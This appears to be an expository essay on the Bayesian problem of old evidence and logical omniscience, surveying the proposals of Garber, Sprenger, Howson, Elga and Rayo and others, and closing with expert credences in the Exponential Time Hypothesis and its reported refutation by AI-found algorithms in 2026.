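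This condition seems too strong. Someone who is certain of Mercury's orbit is also certain that if a given theory of inheritance is true, Mercury has that orbit, but they need not think the theory entails anything about Mercury. Garber had already rejected a similar rule, partly because people can be certain of "if A then B" simply because they are certain that A is false. But van Fraassen is right that the formal model does not define entailment. The user has to supply the meaning by accepting X only on seeing a derivation of E from H.

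Another objection, from Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, is that Garber's model still requires people to be certain of every tautology in the local language, however long. But it lets them doubt a simple truth such as "everything that is F is F" if the language treats it as atomic. They may even recognise a complicated logical connection between two sentences of the local language while doubting an identical connection that depends on the internal structure of H and E. Eells thought that the requirement should depend on how complex a logical fact is, but he offered no measure of complexity. The objection matters more for Garber's infinite language than for the Mercury example, where the language has three atomic sentences and anyone can check its short tautologies.

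### When the discovery should raise confidence

Garber's theorem shows that discovering an entailment X can raise confidence in a theory H. With a negative ε, the same construction makes the discovery lower confidence. Garber states in a note that P(H | X) is greater than P(H) if and only if P(X | H) is greater than P(X | not H). The discovery therefore raises confidence exactly when the person thinks the entailment more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.

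In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) explains why this condition is reasonable for Mercury. General relativity is meant to apply to all large objects, so if it is true, we should expect it to entail known facts about a planet. There is no such justification for applying the condition to a biological hypothesis and Kepler's laws. Garber could not find an informative general account of when the condition holds.

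Richard Jeffrey proposed one in 1983. Let X′ be "H entails not E". Jeffrey assumed that learning that H makes some definite prediction about E, right or wrong, does not lower the credence in H:

P(H | X or X′) ≥ P(H)

His example was Newton, who expected his theory of gravity to have consequences for the tides before he knew what they were. Since E is certain, H cannot be true if it entails "not E", so P(H | X′) is 0. Learning that the prediction is right rules out X′, which makes P(H | X) greater than P(H | X or X′), and therefore greater than P(H).

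John Earman objected that this assumption excludes many theories. Suppose a person considers X and X′ equally likely. Then P(H | X) is twice P(H | X or X′), and so at least twice P(H). No credence can exceed 1, so P(H) can be at most 0.5. But a theory that starts with a credence of 0.6 should presumably be able to gain support in this way too.

Eells adds that the discovery can confirm a theory even when Jeffrey's assumption fails. Suppose the physicist in the example has a credence of 0.5 that general relativity entails the wrong motion for Mercury. Learning only that the theory makes some definite prediction would lower the physicist's credence in the theory from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.88, or about 0.27. Learning that the prediction is correct would still raise it to 0.63.

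Sprenger thinks the assumption confuses a reason to investigate a theory with a reason to believe it. Precise predictions make a theory more useful to test, but they also give it more ways to be false. Earman's own alternatives are not much better. One assumes that learning that H entails E supports H more than learning that H makes no definite prediction about E does. Sprenger objects that this is very close to what Earman was trying to prove.

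Eells concluded that no single rule would determine in every case whether an entailment supports a theory. Jeffrey had imagined a theory of acupuncture that implies the correct reddening of light by gravity. Learning of this implication would make people trust the theory less, because they would suspect that it was inconsistent and so implied everything. Whether an entailment supports a theory therefore depends on the theory's subject and on the person's other beliefs. The same is true of ordinary evidence, for which nobody expects a general rule, so this does not seem to be a special weakness of Garber's answer.

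### Competing explanations

An entailment supports a theory less if rival theories have it too. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson built this into Garber's approach, and they also replaced "entails" with the broader "adequately explains". Their model needs the credence in H in four situations, as in this example:

| | H explains E | H does not explain E |
|---|---|---|
| The best rival explains E | 0.4 | 0.1 |
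| The best rival does not explain E | 0.8 | 0.4 |

They require each credence in the left column to be at least as high as each credence in the right column, and strictly higher except when comparing the two 0.4 cells. The new credence in H is a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.8 after learning that H explains E, and of 0.1 and 0.4 after learning that it does not. Unless both averages are 0.4, learning that H explains E raises the credence in H. The argument doesn't assume anything like Jeffrey's condition.

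Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, found that these conditions allow a credence in H of 0.9 when both theories explain E and only 0.5 when H alone does. A person could then lose confidence in H on learning that it explains the evidence and its rival does not. This cannot happen if the credence in H must also be the same when both theories explain E as when neither does, as it is in the table.

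But Eva and Hartmann prefer a simpler model with one sentence, A, which says that H is the only available hypothesis that accounts for E. They assume only that P(H | A) is greater than P(H | not A), so a person can become more confident in H without becoming certain of A. For example, if these credences stay at 0.8 and 0.2 while the person's credence in A rises from 0.2 to 0.7, their credence in H rises from 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

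This fits the history of Mercury. Le Verrier had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the anomaly, and Hugo von Seeliger had proposed a ring of matter around the sun. Eva and Hartmann argue that neither was a serious competitor by 1915, so Einstein's explanation supported his theory much more than it would have otherwise. Their model answers the historical question if scientists have credences in sentences like A. However, its single assumption is equivalent to saying that A confirms H, so Sprenger's complaint about Earman could also be made about this model.

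Replacing "entails" with "explains" may also help less than it seems to. Kinney considers doctors who know that a patient has lung cancer and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer statistically. They become more confident that the patient smokes, but data on how often smokers get cancer are enough to account for this. If the data are new to the doctors, there is no old-evidence problem, and if they already had the data, the explanation adds nothing. Kinney also considers a fire that breaks out the only time anyone stores two materials together. There are no data on frequency in this case, but Kinney sees no justification for Hartmann and Fitelson's assumptions in it. Einstein's calculation is a deduction, so this criticism does not affect the Mercury case.

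### A scientist who has not seen the data

Sprenger's own solution uses the credences of an imaginary scientist who understands the theories but does not know all the observations. He makes three assumptions about this scientist:

- If H is true and entails E, then E is certain.
- If H is false, whether it entails E makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0.
- If H is true but does not entail E, the probability of E is below a certain limit. The limit is 1 when H and X are independent.

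Sprenger illustrates the second assumption with Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven says he would have bought a winter jacket had he gone, we learn nothing about whether he will buy one now. Sprenger proves from the three assumptions that P(H | E and X) is greater than P(H | E). So learning the entailment further supports the theory for anyone who takes E into account.

A numerical example shows what this adds to Garber's model. Suppose the imaginary scientist has a credence of 0.3 in H and, independently, 0.5 in X. The probability of E is 1 if H is true and entails it, 0.3 if H is true and does not entail it, and 0.1 if H is false. The credence in each combination together with E is:

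| | X true | X false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| H false | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.070 |

Given E alone, the credence in H is 0.195 / 0.265, or about 0.74. Given both E and X, it is 0.150 / 0.185, or about 0.81. H and X were independent at first, but once E is known, X has a probability of about 0.77 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. This difference satisfies the condition from Garber's note, and here it follows from assumptions about how theories bear on data.

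If Einstein's actual credences in 1915 were the ones that the imaginary scientist would have after learning E, then Sprenger's inequality is the same as Garber's. This weakens the objection that Einstein did know about Mercury in 1915 and that the historical question concerns his actual credences. It is less clear that there is a definite set of credences to start from. Eva and Hartmann observe that scientists who understand the theories and data equally well often disagree about such probabilities, as cosmologists do about dark matter. They also see no general reason to accept Sprenger's third assumption, since a person may be nearly certain of E for reasons that have nothing to do with H.

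### Why the orbit still counts as evidence

None of this explains why Mercury's orbit is good evidence today, when physicists have long known both the orbit and the entailment. Garber thought some counterfactual answer would work. On this view, E supports H if learning E would have raised the person's credence in H had they not already known E.

This works well for coin tosses, because a hypothesis about a coin's bias gives a definite probability to any series of results, whether or not anyone has seen them. It is much harder to say what physicists would have believed if they had not known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Van Fraassen notes that they could have remained ignorant of it only if nineteenth-century science had been very different, and physicists in that world might not have taken Einstein seriously. Eells adds that in some cases nobody would have invented the theory without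 the evidence. In others, knowing the evidence may have saved the person's life, so without that knowledge they would be dead and have no credences.

Howson once defended a version that removes E from the person's background knowledge and leaves the rest in place, without imagining a different history. But the rest may include other claims that entail E, so removing E alone is not enough. Going back to the person's credences just before they learned E does not always work either because, as Sprenger notes, their confidence in E may have grown gradually.

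Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, argues that people can set knowledge aside in this way because they do not hold all their beliefs together. For example, someone who cannot name a country with three u's in its name may agree at once that Uruguay is one. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street ran east–west, that a railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that he kept these beliefs in separate compartments and used them for different purposes. Fleisher applies probability theory to each compartment separately to address both of Garber's questions. This makes it more plausible that a person can judge a theory without drawing on a fact they know. But a compartment without the fact must still assign it some credence, and it remains unclear what that credence should be.

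Eells answered the ahistorical question without counterfactuals. He said that E is part of a person's evidence for H if learning E raised their credence in H at some time in the past. This led him to distinguish several cases:

| Order of events | Eells's answer |
|---|---|
| The theory came first, and scientists discovered E later | E raised their confidence when they discovered it, so it is still evidence |
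| E came first, and someone designed the theory to explain it | E itself does not support the theory, though the theory's simplicity or other virtues may |
| E came first, and the theory was not designed to explain it | Discovering the connection between the theory and E raised confidence, so that discovery is still evidence |

The order in which a person learns E and other facts can therefore affect whether they count E as evidence for H or against it. Suppose the credence in H is 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. A person who learns E first goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and counts E as evidence for H. A person who learns F first goes from 0.9 to 0.8 on learning E and counts E as evidence against H. Once both people know E and F, they have the same credence in H.

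The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested avoiding this by starting from an initial set of credences and comparing the credence in H given all the evidence with the credence in H given everything except E. In the example, these credences are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against H regardless of the order in which the person learned the facts. The initial credences need not be ones anybody ever held.

Mercury belongs in the last row of the table, so for Eells the remaining evidence is the discovery of the connection, while physicists say that the orbit itself is the evidence. Howson considers this disagreement a decisive objection to every solution that follows Garber. He accepts that the discovery of the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of the increase in confidence. But a drug could also make someone more confident in general relativity, and nobody would say that the drug confirmed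 it. Howson also finds it bizarre that "H entails E", which is at bottom a statement of arithmetic, should confirm a theory of physics.

By 2017 Howson had given up the counterfactual answer. A theory in which probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, he argued, cannot give a known fact a probability below 1. He turned to objective Bayesianism, which treats probability as a relation between a claim and a stated body of information. If that information leaves out Mercury's orbit, the orbit can have a probability below 1 even though everyone knows about it. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

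odds on H given E = initial odds on H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

General relativity, with the background information, gives Mercury's motion a probability of about 1, while classical gravity, the only serious alternative, gives it a very small one. If that small probability were one in a million, initial odds of 1 to 1,000 for general relativity would become 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Howson does not need exact initial odds, but they cannot be negligible. Otherwise one could "confirm" that the moon is mostly green cheese by joining that claim to an exact report of 100 coin tosses. The combined claim gives those tosses a probability of 1, but that exact sequence is very improbable if the coin is fair.

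This explains well why the orbit is strong evidence, and it matches what physicists say. It still requires deciding what else to leave out along with the orbit, which is much the same difficulty as in the counterfactual answer. It also leaves the historical question open, because in Howson's theory, as in the standard one, every entailment has probability 1, so the theory cannot represent Einstein's state of mind before the calculation. Garber's model can, which suggests that the two apply to different questions.

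Howson acknowledges a related gap in his theory. Mathematicians talk about how probable a conjecture is, given the many instances they have checked. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. He says a proper Bayesian account of such judgements is urgently needed, but his own theory cannot provide one while it assigns probability 1 to everything that mathematicians might one day prove.

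## Watson's note and the logic a limited thinker should see

A theory that gives probability 1 to everything provable also goes wrong about simple decisions. Elga and Rayo (2021) describe one in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours to solve. He will set off a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes slightly more effort than answering without it.

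Watson may obviously read the note, but on the standard theory he may not. Suppose the answer is yes or no, surviving is worth 1,000 units of utility to Watson, and reading costs him 1 unit. The expected utilities are:

| Watson's credences | Answer at once | Read the note first |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the correct answer | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.5 in each answer | 500 | 999 |

A coherent Watson is in the first row, so reading the note only wastes effort. The real Watson is in the second row and gains 499 units by reading it. He doesn't need to trust the note fully to benefit. If his credence that the note is correct is r, reading and following it is worth 1,000r − 1, which beats guessing whenever r is above 0.501.

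Hacking's weakened axioms already permit a credence of 0.5 in each answer. Elga and Rayo want a theory that also rules out obvious mistakes. For example, nobody who understands the word "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

### Why obvious steps are hard to require

It seems natural to require that credence never drops across an obvious entailment. But suppose that A₁ obviously entails A₂, that A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to A₁₀₀. The rule then requires:

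credence in A₁ ≤ credence in A₂ ≤ … ≤ credence in A₁₀₀

So the credence in A₁₀₀ must be at least as high as the credence in A₁, even if nobody can see that A₁ entails A₁₀₀. Many proofs reach a surprising conclusion through obvious steps alone, so the rule still requires logical omniscience.

Skipper and Bjerring reach the same result by considering which situations a person regards as possible. Someone who accepts some axioms but doubts a theorem must regard some situation as possible where the axioms are true and the theorem is not. Some line of the proof must be the first that is not true in that situation, so the situation violates the obvious step leading to that line. A person who ruled out every situation that violates an obvious step would therefore have no doubts about any theorem.

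Both arguments assume that people follow the rule exactly. If credence could drop by 0.01 at each step, a hundred steps could take it from 1 to 0. People do treat long calculations with this kind of caution. Someone who gives each line of a 1,000-line proof an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing a slip should have only about 0.37 credence that the whole proof is free of slips. But allowing such drops doesn't make the rule acceptable, because even a small drop is a mistake when someone can see a single easy step, as with "sunny and windy".

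Giving up coherence altogether causes other problems. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the left ring finger. That finger is both "the second finger from the left" and "the fourth finger from the right", and an incoherent person may expect different results from pressing the key depending on which description they use. A decision theory for such a person needs a principle for choosing between the descriptions.

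### Credences that depend on attention

Elga and Rayo instead give each person several sets of credences. They illustrate the idea with two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it.

The model represents a person by a table that pairs each kind of situation, or *choice condition*, with its own credences. The stuck solver's credence in the spelling of "dreamt" is high when someone has just mentioned the word and low otherwise. People should maximize expected utility using the credences for the condition they are in. Fleisher's compartments are a similar device.

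Within each condition, the credences are coherent over possible worlds. They can still leave a person unsure of a logical truth, because Elga and Rayo include worlds in which words such as "and" do not follow their usual rules. One could object that this turns every logical mistake into a mistake about language. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things it applies to, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that his system was inconsistent. Frege seems to have been wrong about sets rather than words. Elga and Rayo answer that a belief is a pattern across the whole table, and that Frege's was largely a readiness to assert certain sentences and reason from them. This explains Frege's behaviour better than it explains the content of his mistake, but it is enough for decisions like Watson's, which depend on whether a particular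 sentence is true.

Attention determines which logical facts a person must respect. In each condition, the person attends to a few sentences. For any two of these, A and B, Elga and Rayo require *local coherence*:

- The credence in "not A" is 1 minus the credence in A.
- The credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B".
- The credence in "A and B" is no higher than the credence in either A or B.

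Someone who attends to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" therefore cannot be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. When the person attends to new sentences, new facts about "and", "or" and "not" become obvious. The person then conditionalizes on these facts in every condition, so the facts remain available later.

### Watson thinks before betting

Moriarty next offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence below is true. In it, S means "it is sunny", W means "it is windy", and the symbols &, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

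((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The sentence is a contradiction. The left half is true exactly when S is, and the right half requires W to be true but not both S and W. At first Watson sees only a long formula. Elga and Rayo offer a simple model of his ignorance, in which the truth of every sentence, however complex, is like an independent toss of a fair coin until he learns how it depends on its parts. If Watson works from the outside in, his credence in the sentence changes like this:

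| What Watson has just noticed | Credence in the whole sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 |
| The whole sentence needs both halves to be true | 1/4 |
| The right half needs both of its parts to be true | 1/8 |
| The left half needs only one of its parts to be true | 3/16 |
| S & ¬W needs both S and ¬W | 1/8 |
| (S & W) ∨ W needs only one of its parts to be true | 3/16 |
| S & W and W & S each need both S and W | 1/8 |
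| ¬(W & S) is true only if W & S is false | 0 |

The credence rises twice before it reaches 0. The bet seems worth buying at any credence above 1/20, so Watson would lose £5 if he stopped even one step early.

Thinking can still be a good choice by his own initial credences. Buying at once has an expected gain of 1/2 × £100 − £5, or £45. If he expects a full analysis to settle the question, he will buy only if the sentence is true, for an expected gain of 1/2 × £95, or £47.50. The analysis is worth £2.50, as in Good's theorem, which is more than the £2.10 cost of seven steps at 30p each. None of the first six steps would change his decision, so he has to judge all seven together. Elga and Rayo treat attending to a formula as an act to be chosen for its expected utility, but they acknowledge that working out this expected utility also takes thought.

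The objection about small steps has a plausible answer in this model. At any moment only a few steps are obvious to Watson, so he can be uncertain of the conclusion. If he attends to every step, he becomes certain, as a person who has followed a whole proof should be. He isn't required to attend to them all, because doing so takes effort.

Local coherence still idealizes Watson's memory, since it assumes he never forgets a step. It can also be too strict. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a poker player may know that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart and 1/52 of being the ace of hearts, yet not immediately see that the chance of an ace or a heart is 16/52. Local coherence counts this as a failure, though most people would excuse it. Elga and Rayo expect that no concise mathematical definition of "obvious" will fit actual people.

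### A budget of inference steps

Skipper and Bjerring describe which credences a person could reach with n steps of reasoning, using a fixed list of rules. They place no logical constraints on the person's present credences. For example, if the only rule is to infer X from "X and Y", it takes one step to get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B", and another to get to A. Someone limited to one step can reach "A and B" but not A. Small steps do not add up to omniscience because each one counts toward the limit.

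The person divides their credence among *impossible worlds* as well as possible ones. An impossible world is any set of sentences that is incomplete or inconsistent. Reasoning adds sentences to these worlds, and each world keeps its share of credence. Suppose that a football fan's credence is divided between two such worlds:

| Sentences in the world | Credence |
|---|---|
| "It is raining", "if it rains, the match is off", "if the match is off, the pub is full" | 0.6 |
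| The two "if" sentences only | 0.4 |

The fan's credence that the pub is full starts at 0, because neither world contains that sentence. One step of reasoning adds "the match is off" to the first world, so the fan's credence in that sentence becomes 0.6. A second step adds "the pub is full" to the same world, and the credence in that sentence also becomes 0.6. Skipper and Bjerring prove in general that if B follows from A within n steps, a person can, through some n steps of reasoning, become at least as confident of B as they were of A. The person can also become certain of any sentence with an n-step proof.

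Conditional credence needs a new definition, because an impossible world may contain the sentences A and B separately without containing the sentence "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring define the credence in A given B as the total credence of the worlds that contain both sentences, divided by the total credence of the worlds that contain B. This definition preserves Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability.

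The model treats every step as equally hard and leaves out the effort of choosing which step to take, which is most of the work of finding a proof. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago also objected that it describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference within reach, since most would be useless. That is true, but under their framework it isn't a mistake even to remain more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny".

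The definitions also have the awkward consequence that the credence in an ordinary sentence can rise but never fall, because reasoning adds sentences to a world but never removes the world. If Watson started with a credence of 1/2 in Moriarty's sentence, he could prove its negation, become certain of the negation, and still have a credence of 1/2 in the sentence itself. To turn down the bet, he needs a rule that eliminates possibilities, such as conditionalization or Pettigrew's superconditioning.

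### Probabilities for arithmetic

A theory can also limit which sentences a person has to consider together. Gaifman (2004) takes this approach in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, which inspired Elga and Rayo's local coherence. A person's credences need to be coherent only over a limited stock of sentences, given the logical relations that the person can establish within it. A theorem must have credence 1 if the stock contains every line of a proof, but it can have a lower credence if a necessary line is missing.

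Suppose someone wants to know whether 1,000,003 is prime but has not divided it by anything. About one in 14 numbers of this size is prime, so a reasonable starting credence is 0.07. The last digit shows that 2 and 5 do not divide the number, and the digits add up to 4, so 3 does not divide it either. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 multiplies the proportion of primes by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, so the credence rises to about 0.27.

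Gaifman cites the randomized tests for primes published by Michael Rabin and by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen in the 1970s and 1980. A prime always passes the Solovay–Strassen test, while an odd number that is not prime passes at most half the time. If 1,000,003 passes ten independent runs, the odds that it is prime are multiplied by at least 1,024, which raises the credence from 0.27 to at least 0.997. Finding a divisor would reduce it to 0.

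These credences are useful long before there is a proof, but coherence alone does not determine where they start. The person chose to treat 1,000,003 as a typical number near a million, and someone who thought of it as three more than a power of ten might start with a different frequency. Coherence within the stock is still an idealization, because thirty logically unrelated sentences can be true or false in about a billion combinations, and nobody checks that many.

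### Whether omniscience is an ideal

Some philosophers think that these models describe only how people fall short of perfect rationality, which would require knowing all of logic. Dogramaci (2018) argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that a perfectly rational person is one who breaks no rule of rationality, and that no such rule requires unlimited speed or memory, which are matters of calculating ability.

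David Christensen had defended the ideal with an example about a hiker, Kelly. She is confident that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational, and Christensen argued that a thinker who avoided every mistake of this kind would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, while most theorems don't interest her. He adopts a rule from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. When a claim interests people, or ought to, they must believe it if it follows from what they know by a simple step or if they recognise that it follows. They may ignore other consequences. This blocks the argument from small steps, because people usually have no interest in the intermediate lines of a proof they have never seen.

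Watson, however, is extremely interested in the answer to Moriarty's problem, so his excuse has to be that the answer does not follow by a simple step. Dogramaci does not define "simple". Christensen also compared rationality to chess, where even Garry Kasparov plays less than ideally. Dogramaci objects that a chess player has to move, while a believer can withhold judgment. That objection holds for idle questions, but Watson has to answer by noon, so his position is more like the chess player's.

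Dogramaci's own rules concern how people should change their credences by reasoning. If someone is considering a claim and a proof that puts them in a position to know it, they must become certain of the claim because of the proof. If someone can know that p is not true unless q is, but is more confident of p than of q, they must raise their credence in q or lower their credence in p. The second rule does not determine which, and Garber had made the same complaint about Good's evolving probabilities.

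Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) by examining the word "ought". A person ought to do whatever is best given the circumstances held fixed, and speakers can vary which ones they hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00, but she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. Both statements are true. Similarly, Watson ought to give the correct answer without help, and he ought to read the note given that he cannot solve the problem in seconds. These judgements don't contradict each other, although only the second helps Watson decide.

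Carr considers the ideal judgement more fundamental because it does not depend on which human limits we choose to excuse. People excuse poor memory but not bias, and Carr thinks only convention separates the two. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that a norm is robust only if the central results about ideal thinkers also hold in other contexts.

David Thorstad answered Carr in 2024 with a defence of bounded rationality, the view that people should be judged by what they can do with their limited abilities. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* explains that Thorstad separates limits that belong to a person's lasting mental architecture from those that do not. For example, the capacity of working memory is a lasting limit, but its current contents are not. Thorstad accepts that, on this view, what is rational varies from person to person.

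This variation seems harmless in Watson's case. With the utilities given earlier, answering at once is better for anyone whose credence in the correct answer is above 0.999. A brilliant logician might therefore ignore the note while Watson reads it. Both maximize expected utility, but with different credences. It is harder to say which credences each ought to have, and Carr's objection still has some force on that question.

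Lopez-Wild proposes an intermediate position, *computable Bayesianism*. It assumes a thinker can do only what some computer program could do, but sets no limit on time or memory. If no program could satisfy a norm, the norm does not apply to real thinkers. This standard is the same for everyone and is still consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Lopez-Wild applies it to a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. Each number must have probability 0, and so must every finite set of numbers, while the set of all numbers has probability 1. Suppose a program reads the members of a set one at a time and has to estimate the set's probability. After reading the numbers from 1 to m, it cannot determine whether the set ends there and has probability 0, or includes every number and has probability 1. Any estimate it gives will be badly wrong for one of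 these sets. Lopez-Wild concludes that real thinkers cannot have such credences. The conclusion depends, however, on how the program receives the set. If each set came with a label marking it as finite or as missing only finitely many numbers, a program could correctly answer 0 or 1 from the label alone.

No program can identify every logical truth, so computable Bayesianism does not require full logical omniscience. But a program with unlimited time can check any truth table, including the one for Moriarty's bet. The position therefore does not excuse a person who misses the answer because they have only a few seconds to work it out.

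## Expert confidence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A patient person could solve Watson's puzzle, but researchers also have to decide how far to trust claims that nobody knows how to settle. A few have published their credences as numbers. One of these claims, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026, so we can now compare what experts believed with the answer.

### 3-SAT and the two hypotheses

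The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a formula such as this one:

(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and (not y or z or w)

Each bracket is a *clause*, which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting all four variables to true works. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

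Ryan Williams described a simple shortcut for 3-SAT in an interview with Peterman, *MIT Complexity Theorist*. A clause with three variables rules out one of their eight possible settings. An algorithm can therefore pick a clause, try only the other seven settings, and repeat on what remains of the formula. This takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.913ⁿ. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ, according to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

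Each of these running times can be written as 2^(cn), and c is about 0.386 for the record. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that there is some fixed c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k variables. For every k, there are algorithms that solve formulas with n variables in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, but their advantage shrinks as k grows. SETH is the claim that this is unavoidable because, for every ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, no algorithm can solve k-SAT for every k in 1.999ⁿ steps, and the same holds for any other base below 2.

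SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies that P does not equal NP. If P equalled NP, some algorithm would solve 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, which for large n is far fewer than the 2^(cn) steps ETH requires.

### Credences on record

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018), Williams gave a credence of 0.25 to SETH, 0.70 to ETH and 0.80 to P ≠ NP. He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and said that their order mattered more. The order is coherent because SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, and no claim gets a higher credence than one it implies.

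Williams told Peterman that his figure for P ≠ NP had been about 0.75 until his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected. His main reason for doubt was that researchers keep finding surprisingly fast algorithms, while proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everyone expected. His intuitions about what algorithms can do had often been wrong, so he trusted them less.

Williams was even more sceptical about SETH. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk from about 2014, he said that he believed it was false and that this was a minority opinion. He joked that his chances of being proved wrong in his lifetime were "nil". Proving him wrong would require a proof of SETH, which would also prove P ≠ NP.

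Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with William Gasarch, thought Williams was far too doubtful that P and NP are different. In the blog's *NP is Hard* (2018), he called a 20 per cent chance that P equals NP nearly 20 points too high. He thought that arguments from past surprises cherry-pick a few results and ignore the many theorems that turned out as expected. Such arguments are like expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people have won. He added that the field's major surprises had come in its first two decades.

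Most theorists were closer to Fortnow's view. Gasarch polled them in 2002, 2012 and 2019, and the share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61 to 83 to 88 per cent. These figures measure how many people held that opinion, not how confident each person was. A hundred people with a credence of 0.6 would produce the same result as a hundred with 0.99. Gasarch also notes in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* that some respondents were not theorists.

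Besides Williams's number, there is little record of how confident experts were in ETH itself. In about 2024 Gasarch wrote a note saying that ETH was widely believed and that he believed it too, but he didn't say how probable he thought it was. He published the note in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), only after the refutation.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that refutes ETH. Fortnow sets out the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed k, the algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula can be satisfied, and even counts the solutions. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is 2 raised to a constant times this quantity:

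n × log log n / √(log n)

ETH requires the exponent to be at least some fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction is log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, it falls like this:

| Number of variables | Fraction of n in the exponent |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 12/64 ≈ 0.19 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 16/256 ≈ 0.06 |

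Whatever value of c a defender of ETH proposes, the fraction eventually falls below it. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

Anthropic had found its own refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

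The result has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with this running time tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Nobody could have discovered this algorithm's advantage by timing it on real inputs, so decades of experience with practical 3-SAT programs were poor evidence about ETH.

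### Results that depended on the hypotheses

Researchers studied ETH and SETH largely because so much followed from them. These are some of the conclusions that have lost their support:

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| ETH | Finding the largest clique in a network, a set of points that are all linked to each other, takes a number of steps exponential in the number of points |
| ETH | For finding a clique of k points among n, trying every set of k points is essentially the best method |
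| SETH | Given n lists of 0s and 1s, finding two that never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps |
| SETH | Finding the fewest single-character edits that turn one text of length n into another takes about n² steps |

Fortnow points out that these conclusions may still be true. The proofs that connect them to ETH and SETH are still correct, but a proof that starts from a false assumption gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

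In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had explained why the field takes this risk. Computer scientists lack the tools to prove that most problems are hard, so they prove that one problem is hard if another is. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future. Cryptography involves the same kind of risk. A designer may prove that breaking a code would require solving some problem quickly, but that guarantees security only if the problem is hard for keys of the size people use. ETH can't establish this, because it concerns how running time grows as n increases without limit. For the same reason, if ETH were false, that wouldn't show that any particular code is weak.

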